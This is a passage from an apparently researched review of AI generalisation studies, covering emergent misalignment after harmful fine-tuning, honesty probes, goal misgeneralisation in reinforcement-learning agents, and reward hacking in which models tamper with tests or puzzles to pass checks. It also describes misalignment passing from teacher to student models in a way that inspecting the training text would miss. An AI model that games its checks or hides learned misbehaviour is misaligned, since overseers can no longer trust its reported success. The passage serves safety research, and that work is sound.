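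The model had not simply learned to choose one position, either. When a walk has no repeats, the misaligned answer in the trained task is the last step. That is the aligned answer to "last or first", so a model that had learned to give the last step would have become more aligned on that task. One possible explanation is that the second stage taught the aligned answers to all the tasks through a shared change, which the last stage partly undid. Consistent with this, the researchers found a single direction in the network's internal activity that could produce misalignment in every cell. Adding it to the aligned model at five times its natural strength cut aligned answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the misaligned model raised them only from 55% to 64%.

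The researchers built a better test of similarity from four World 2 tasks designed to differ by known amounts. Each task divides the 64 steps into two halves. The aligned answer is the first step on the walk that belongs to one half, and the misaligned answer is the first that belongs to the other. The halves in the other three tasks shared 28, 24 and 16 of their 32 steps with the corresponding halves in the trained task. Two random halves would share 16 on average, so the last task is essentially unrelated to the trained one. Behaviour spread less as either the domain or the task became less similar to the one used in training, but the drop was sharper when the task changed.

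This supports the claim that trained behaviour spreads more by task than by domain, with two reservations. Domain similarity and task similarity are on different scales, so changes in the two can't be compared exactly. Every prompt also starts with a label for its task but not for its domain, which probably makes it easier for a network to tie a new behaviour to the task.

In World 1, misalignment also spread further from one domain to the others on tasks the aligned model did more accurately. This is partly because the model's behaviour on those tasks also changed more in the training domain, but a weaker correlation remained after the researchers allowed for that. They suggest that a model does a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so a change in one domain affects the others. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six tasks.

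### The same grid with real prompts

To see whether real harmful answers spread in the same way, Askin and colleagues built a parallel grid from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each of the 12 cells had 4,100 training prompts, with a safe and a harmful answer to each. They fine-tuned open chat models of 7 to 14 billion weights on the harmful answers from one cell and tested them on all 12. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

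Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and it varied much less with the topic. The training task also affected overall misalignment. With OLMo-3-7B, average misalignment across all 12 cells ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. Grouping the same models by training topic gave averages between 45.5% and 47.9%.

The prompts could explain part of this. "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" leaves a lot of room for a coherent but harmful reply, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves little. When a language model rated prompts by how much room they left for such a reply, the higher-rated prompts drew more misaligned answers. In the synthetic worlds, however, every question has a misaligned answer available, yet the spread still depended on the task.

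However, neither answer in the synthetic worlds is harmful, so these worlds can't show what a concept of harm adds in a large model. A large model has read about malicious people and may connect bad medical advice with other things they would say. The synthetic worlds also leave out how severe the harm is.

The researchers also studied how misalignment passes from one chat model to another. They made a "teacher" by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers from one cell, and started a "student" from the same original model. In one method, the student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given each token. Llama students trained this way gave misaligned answers 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 52.1% for their teachers. Students that imitated the teachers' answers, with the bad ones removed, reached 29.8%. Removing the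 student's own misaligned answers before each update didn't prevent the transfer, so a developer who inspected only the training text could miss it.

### Predicting where misalignment will appear

In the synthetic worlds, similarity is part of the design. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to measure similarity inside ordinary language models. Before harmful fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged it. They measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, another language model scored how evil the model's answers to the test prompts were.

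*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so forecasts for single prompts are probably less reliable. The paper also reports that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

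The form of the training data mattered a lot, as the task did in the grid experiments. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, turning a question about donating blood into a function to complete, and rewrote insecure code as advice. With the content unchanged, the code format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The test questions were conversational, so they resembled advice more than code. With the advice datasets, though, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so a prompt's distance from that data may partly measure how much room the prompt leaves for harm. The insecure-code data did not have this problem.

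Li and colleagues use these results to argue against two popular explanations. One is that all emergently misaligned models share a general direction of misalignment in their internal activity. Erasing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but erasing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised the medical-advice model's misalignment to 15.3%. This is good evidence that the same direction does not explain misalignment for every dataset.

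The other explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a malicious persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with internal features that can turn the misbehaviour up or down. Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to be evil and found that, on average, a prompt's distance from the training data no longer predicted their behaviour. But the models differed widely. For OLMo, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as with fine-tuning (−0.65), while for Gemma the instruction reversed its sign. These results count against a complete switch to an evil persona that is equally strong everywhere, but they still fit a persona that becomes more active on prompts close to the training data.

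Researchers also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it. Differences in data probably explain some of the disagreement, since the format of the examples alone can halve the effect.

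### Does honesty extend to questions nobody can check?

Developers want good behaviour to spread. They can reward a model for honest answers when people can check them, but they also want honest answers to questions that are too hard to check. Training on checkable questions doesn't distinguish the rule "say what you know" from the rule "say what people will believe".

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed a way to study this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Researchers would start with a model that has learned to predict English and French text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They would assume that people can check its answers about grammar and word meanings but not about tone, and so train it for accuracy only on grammar and meanings. The model must still know something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Bilingual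 people would then judge whether its answers about tone are accurate.

Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He thought success was more likely if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. Training against such replies would leave models that either answer truthfully about tone or give convincing false answers. Since the model already has to answer truthfully about grammar and meanings, answering everything truthfully might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%.

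He wanted to use only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from many, because the real problem also has few: questions people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with careful thought, questions that need very thorough analysis, and questions they never get right. He also worried that success with French might be misleading, because ordinary text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing bluffs about it. A model that plays Go and answers questions about the game would be a cleaner test.

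### The shortest-path project

Wang, Westover and Zhao studied this question with a small algorithmic task in their student project, *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*. A graph is a set of numbered points, or vertices, with links between some of them. The students first trained a transformer from scratch to give the length of the shortest path from vertex 1 to vertex 2 in graphs with 3 to 15 vertices. They reasoned that the network would have to learn about the distances to vertices along the way.

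They then fine-tuned it to report those distances, but only in graphs with 3 to 7 vertices, which represent the questions people can check. They tested whether the network could also report the distances it had learned for larger graphs in the first stage. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is measured in links.

| Target vertex | Graph size | Mean squared error | Typical error |
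|---|---|---|---|
| On the path (fine-tuning task) | 3 to 7 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| On the path, numbered 3 to 7 | 3 to 15 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| On the path, any number | 3 to 15 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Anywhere | 3 to 7 | 61 | 7.8 |
| Anywhere, numbered 3 to 7 | 3 to 15 | 47 | 6.9 |
| Anywhere | 3 to 15 | 73 | 8.5 |

For vertices on the path, the new skill carried over to larger graphs fairly well. The error grew, but rounding would usually still give the right whole number. The network did slightly better when the target's number had appeared as a target in fine-tuning.

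The model failed badly on vertices off the path, even in small graphs. The students hadn't expected it to succeed there, because the first stage didn't require it to work out those distances. The size of the error also suggests a simpler cause. The typical error of 7.8 probably comes mostly from vertices with no path to vertex 1, since two connected vertices in a graph of seven can be at most six links apart. The data mark these unreachable vertices with a large number that stands for infinity, and the fine-tuning examples never included them.

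The students concluded that it is hard to predict when a model will generalise. Their project is a reasonable test of whether training on easy cases can make a model's answers reflect more of what it has already learned. It doesn't test whether the training produces honesty rather than bluffing, because no competing rule favoured a wrong answer in the large graphs.

### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful speakers

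Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) did include a rival answer in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They gave each arithmetic operator two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and chose at random which one to call true. "Truth" is therefore only a label here, as it is for the two answers in the synthetic worlds. Each equation begins with a speaker's name. A truthful speaker uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

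The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on equations by seven speakers. Three speakers used all four operators, and the other four used only three. The researchers then tested which meaning the model would give the fourth operator when the speaker was one who had not used it in training.

The result depended on the first three speakers. In one version of the data, two of them were truthful about every operator and the third about none. The model then gave the true answer for the fourth operator when a new speaker had been truthful about the three familiar ones, and the false answer when the speaker had been untruthful about them. In the other version, each of the first three speakers was truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap, so the model had no consistent pattern to extend. It even gave the false answer for the most truthful new speaker,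 whose closest match among the first three used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

So the model extended honesty to a new case when its training data contained consistently honest speakers. Seeing the true meaning of every operator wasn't enough, since the model had seen that in both versions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simpler than real text, where a model must infer who is speaking, truthful people sometimes disagree, and the truth may be harder to work out than a falsehood.

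The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read answers from the network's internal activity just before it replied. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whoever was speaking. The probes did much worse at recovering the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one based on the speaker.

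Larger pretrained models also keep information about the truth after learning to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion weights to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, a model given the name "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

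The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of these probes scored 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The 0.79 is about three quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher one.

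This is encouraging for Christiano's problem, but only the probe extended from easy, trusted cases to hard, untrusted ones. The model still gave Bob's wrong answers. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to say instead of what was true.

### Does fine-tuning remove an ability or mask it?

If a network can hold two answers and output either one, fine-tuning may change which it outputs and leave the underlying abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using strings generated by a grammar. They trained transformers from scratch on several tasks, including counting how often the letter a, b or c occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models only to count b's.

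The fine-tuning data could contain a shortcut, because the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. A model that already counted a's well could get every answer right by counting a's and adding one. Models that had rarely counted b's in pre-training used the shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern didn't hold. Models with more practice counting b's tended to learn the intended rule, provided some fine-tuning examples broke the pattern.

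After fine-tuning, the models that took the shortcut seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. But if fine-tuning used a low learning rate, which keeps each update small, a probe could still read the number of a's from the network's internal activity. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a wrapper, because it changes how the model uses an ability without changing the ability itself.

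They also retrained the models to count a's. Models that had often counted b's in pre-training recovered within 1,000 updates, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500. Recovery within 1,000 updates is good evidence that the ability had survived, but recovery in 3,000 is weaker evidence because it is much closer to 4,500. With a higher learning rate, the probes detected less of the old count in models that had used the shortcut, so fine-tuning can do more than mask an ability.

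A test on simple English stories gave similar results. One method of fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 300 updates of training to write twists, the share rose to 69% for the fine-tuned model and 44% for the model that had never seen them.

Later work on emergent misalignment is consistent with masking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In the grid of real prompts, Askin and colleagues found that training on safe answers from almost any one cell brought misalignment close to zero, whichever cell had caused it. Good behaviour therefore spread more evenly than bad behaviour, perhaps because these models had already been through extensive safety training. Unlike the counting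 experiments, neither study included a comparison with a model that had never learned the good behaviour. Without that comparison, a quick recovery might only mean that safe answers are easy to learn.

If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing abilities, then what a model practised in pre-training should affect how far a new habit spreads. Askin and colleagues tested this in World 2 by varying the share of misaligned answers in pre-training from 32.5% to 100%. They then gave every model the same training on aligned answers, followed by a few misaligned examples from one cell. For the easiest task, the share of misaligned answers in the other cells stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15%, and also rose relative to the share in the cell that supplied the misaligned examples. Earlier practice with misaligned answers seems to have mattered only when the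 model found the task difficult, though the researchers trained just one model for each of the four pre-training mixtures.

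## What do agents trained by reward pursue in new environments?

The models discussed so far mostly give answers. Reinforcement learning can also train an agent, which takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game. If two goals earn the same reward in every training environment, the reward does not favour the one the designers intended.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates every level. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

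Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the agent instead gets stuck or runs into enemies, its skills have failed. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

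Goal misgeneralisation also differs from choosing the wrong reward. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it earned little reward in the new levels. When the reward is wrong, an agent can score highly while doing something nobody wanted.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent had apparently learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right when choosing actions and reaching the wall when estimating reward.

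The agent misgeneralised much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A little variety helped less in another game, where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

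Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to cover any learning system. They also required that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little more training would be enough for it to succeed. Under this definition, the model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it.

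One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties that it could observe. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was simply incompetence.

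Another example involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the model had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher first responded "What's 6?" The researchers designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

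### Why the wrong goal can survive training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses what happens when only a few training levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1, and the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the wall then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best average score, it can end with this agent. The argument shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, having the coin away from the wall in 2% of levels was enough to prevent most of the problem.

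*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for training environments in which the two goals lead to exactly the same best behaviour. If a training method could produce any of the agents that perform perfectly in training, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Real training methods favour some of these agents over others, for instance through simplicity bias, so we can't infer from this result how likely the failure is either.

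Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's score. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the coin, these will include levels where it misses the coin, so training concentrates on them. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score will be within the same margin of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

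In generated grid worlds, agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though the methods didn't always prevent misgeneralisation. The methods also depend on being able to generate levels that reveal the problem and to reward the agent correctly in them. A designer can do both in CoinRun, but it would be harder for a situation that nobody has thought to simulate.

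### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a less simple explanation.

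The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid will barely detect a red line on a black background, but it will detect a yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Given a red line and a green line, agents that differed only in their random seeds split about evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference.

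An agent's preference between the red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from which grid the network happened to use. The original test was also flawed because shrinking the images for the agent hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

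Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

### Brown and Young's maze experiments

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its whole training history. They generated 8-by-8 mazes in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal object in each training maze was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

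They trained 12 agents from random weights, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects, producing 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding green and two new shapes brought the number of possible objects to 24, which makes 276 pairs. Every agent made 100 attempts at each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

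Most of these agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects, or even seen some of the objects, so their choices might have been inconsistent. An agent could prefer a red cross to a blue ring, the ring to a green plus, and the plus to the red cross. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

```
chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))
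```

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring object's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the other quarter, repeating this until they had tested every quarter.

In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This excludes near-ties, where the rates at which the agent chose the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. A single ranking therefore describes most of an agent's clear preferences. But the scores came from the agent's own behaviour in the test mazes, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ranking from the agent's training.

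### What the agents came to prefer

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects with a given feature to see what that feature contributed. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though the result with the yellow gem had seemed to show the opposite. The balance depended on the feature. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

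Agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage.

The agents learned less about a new goal when it shared a feature with the old one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A likely reason is that it already headed for red objects, so it earned the reward without learning much about the new shape. Some agents' rewards didn't drop at all when the goal changed in this way.

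So order also matters when two goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much more if the cross came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

Each agent was trained with only one seed, so any one agent's preference could be due to chance, as the experiments with yellow lines showed. The averages are more reliable because each combines many agents with related training histories.

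### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden variables, one for each colour and shape in the tests. It has four steps:

1. Use the hidden variables to calculate how much the agent values each feature, and add the values of an object's colour and shape to get the object's value, *v*.
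2. Turn values into probabilities. Each object gets a weight of e^*v*, reaching neither gets a weight of 1, and each outcome's probability is its share of the total.
3. Simulate training by repeatedly adjusting the hidden variables to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A second stage starts from wherever the first one ended.
4. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice in every test pair.

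The simulation maximises *p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of reaching the goal and *h*(*p*) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The uncertainty term keeps the values from growing forever. When the maze has no extra objects, each stage moves the goal's value towards 1/τ.

Some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The method uses 57 numbers to describe these effects, as well as τ and the starting value. It fits the numbers to the agents' observed choices and uses the same ones for every agent.

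For a small example, suppose the only features that matter are red and cross. Cross gains value three times as fast as red, both start at zero, and 1/τ is 2. If training runs long enough for each goal to reach a value of 2, the two features share the necessary increase in proportion to their speeds:

```
increase for a feature = (2 − current value of the goal) × feature's speed / total speed of the goal's features
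```

Training on a red cross therefore raises red by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and cross by 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. If the agent first trains on a plain red object, whose shape has no effect, red rises to 2. A red cross is then already worth 2, so training on it next changes nothing, and cross stays at 0. If the red cross comes first and the plain red object second, red rises from 0.5 to 2 and cross stays at 1.5.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Chance of choosing a blue cross over a red ring |
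|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Plain red, then red cross | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Red cross, then plain red | 2 | 1.5 | 38% |

The last column assumes that the agent reaches one of the two objects and that blue and ring have no value. The last two agents trained on the same goals in different orders but have very different preferences. A 1972 theory of animal conditioning, which partly inspired the method, predicts a similar effect called blocking, in which an animal that has learned to rely on one signal learns little about a second signal presented alongside the first.

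The fitted numbers match the preferences in the mazes. The learning speed was 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red has a lower learning speed than cross but a higher one than diamond, which explains why the two agents trained on red objects preferred different features.

The table shows how well the method predicts the results of kinds of training it was not fitted to, which is a harder test. It gives the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

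| Prediction method | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without extra objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The full method had about half the error of the equal-chance predictions for two-stage training, and slightly less than that for training with extra objects. Taking the first stage into account improved the predictions a lot, but using the order of the stages improved them only a little. Order can therefore matter greatly for particular pairs of goals but explain little of the variation across all agents.

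The method had an error of 0.1513 when fitted to all the agents. The lowest possible error for any method that adds up separate feature values was 0.1247, so a better simulation of training could improve the predictions only modestly while still adding up these values. Adding up values suits objects made from a colour and a shape, but may not suit goals that don't divide into independent parts.

The experiments also leave out much of what matters for more advanced agents. They used one kind of image-processing network and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training. The agents only chose between two visible objects in a small maze. They used no language and didn't have to plan over long periods, so the results can't show how training shapes a goal that an agent describes in words or pursues through many intermediate steps.

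### When a model can cheat its reward

The maze agents' rewards matched what the researchers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. It is often hard to measure because checking whether the model did the task takes a lot of work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an arithmetic puzzle that a program can check exactly.

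The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For 3, 5 and 8 with a target of 16, one solution is (5 − 3) × 8. The model returns its solution along with the code that tests it, and can alter both. The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues define hacking as a training reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. The model can hack by tampering with either the test or the puzzle.

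Only two of eight open language models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle. All eight were pretrained, so some may have had similar tricks in their earlier training data.

The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that earned the training reward, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat.

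After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, hacking rose to between 80% and 90% in two of the larger models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked 96% of the time in the final evaluation. As these two models hacked more, they solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the small share of hacks in the original data caused the model trained on it to hack. Those examples also seem to have affected how that model hacked, since it almost always tampered with the test, while a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone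 changed the puzzle.

Filtering out the hacks requires checking every example against the true reward. Penalising tampering during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. Telling the model not to tamper reduced hacking faster but harmed honest performance. With the stricter of two instructions, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

### Does the hacking spread?

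Khalifa and colleagues next gave the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard collection. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a hack, such as code that gave only the answers those tests required. A genuine attempt with a bug did not count as a hack.

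For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacks made up 3% of these solutions before any of this training and 38% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The rates were lower on harder problems from LeetCode, with a maximum of 14%. The language model's judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's, so the large increases are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The models hacked these problems differently from the puzzles, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that they had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. Penalising tampering on the puzzles also reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports a link between the two. But the new problems used almost the same instructions and file format, including the statement that only passing the test would earn a reward. The results therefore show only that hacking spreads to other coding tasks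 presented in a similar way. Countdown-Code also involves only obvious tampering within a single reply, so it can't show whether a model would conceal its cheating during a long task.

### Rewarding answers that resemble demonstrations

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used Countdown-Code to test a training method called VARL. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish example solutions from the first model's own. The reward is

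```
reward = (1 if the test passes, otherwise 0) × discriminator's probability that the solution is an example
```

A hack still passes the test, but it gets little reward if the discriminator identifies it as the model's output. The example solutions came from o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks.

After fine-tuning on these examples and then ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked more than 96% of the time. With VARL instead, it hacked 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with training directly on the true reward. Keeping the model close to its fine-tuned version, a common safeguard, did not prevent hacking.

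Hacking rose briefly around step 30 of VARL training and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them. For example, suppose half of the model's passing solutions are hacks, compared with 10% of the examples. If the discriminator gets equal numbers from each source, a hack has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, chance of being an example, and an honest solution has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, chance. Honest solutions would therefore receive almost four times as much reward.

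By the same calculation, hacks would earn as much as honest solutions when they make up 10% of the model's solutions, and more when they make up less. A perfect discriminator would therefore leave some hacking in place, so the fall to 1% must have a further cause. The model may have hacked very little at the start and become good enough at the puzzle that it rarely needed to. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. It depends on examples of the desired behaviour, and if most of those were hacks, the same reward would favour hacking.

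## What do these experiments tell us about large language models?

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny compared with the systems people use. Whether a result from one of them carries over to a large language model depends on which of four claims someone is making. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Extra evidence it needs |
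|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | A network can pass every ordinary test and follow an unintended rule elsewhere | None, to refute "this never happens"; a real instance, to say that it happens in large models |
| A given cause produces it | Copying centre-embedded sentences makes models more likely to learn sentence structure | The same change to a larger model's data, with other things held fixed and several seeds |
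| Large models use the same mechanism | Language models add numbers by placing them on circles | Finding the mechanism inside a large model and showing that altering it changes the answers |
| Large models will succeed or fail likewise | Large models can't combine functions they have only practised separately | Tests of large models under matching conditions, or a trend across sizes that correctly predicts a new size |

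A small experiment can show that good test scores don't guarantee that a model has learned the intended rule. One network that passes every ordinary test and then follows an unintended rule is enough. Anyone who thinks large models are an exception has to explain what makes them different. But the experiment doesn't show how often large models fail this way, or whether they do at all.

When an experiment identifies a cause, the direction of its effect is more likely to carry over to large language models than the size. For example, the amount of exposure a model needed to a new story setting varied even within the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. It is better to repeat the experiment with ordinary text, as Askin and colleagues did with their matching grids of synthetic and natural-language prompts.

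One of the last two claims can be true without the other. Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly but use different methods, so models that behave similarly may not share a mechanism. A forecast can also succeed when nobody knows the mechanism. For example, general attention statistics predicted which rule a bracket model would follow.

### Nanda's method

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of modular addition, recommends four steps for learning about large models from small ones. Researchers first simplify a puzzling phenomenon to the smallest setting that still shows it. They then reverse-engineer the network in as much detail as they can. Next, they decide which findings should hold more widely and, if possible, turn them into automatic tests. Finally, they verify those findings on larger models, other tasks, different seeds or earlier stages of training.

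The broad finding from the work on modular addition was that a general method can form gradually while test accuracy stays flat. The circles were a detail of the task, and Nanda guessed that none of that mathematics would carry over to other problems. He seems to have been too cautious, since *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) cites later work in which pretrained language models also represented numbers with waves. So it can be hard to tell in advance which findings from a small network are general.

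Nanda was also less excited about algorithmic tasks than about several other kinds of interpretability research, and he thinks it is hard to design a small model that keeps what matters about a large one. Researchers have already traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out who receives a gift in a sentence that names two people and then repeats the giver's name. Nanda suggested checking the approach by training a tiny network on a simulated version of this task and seeing whether it learns the same algorithm.

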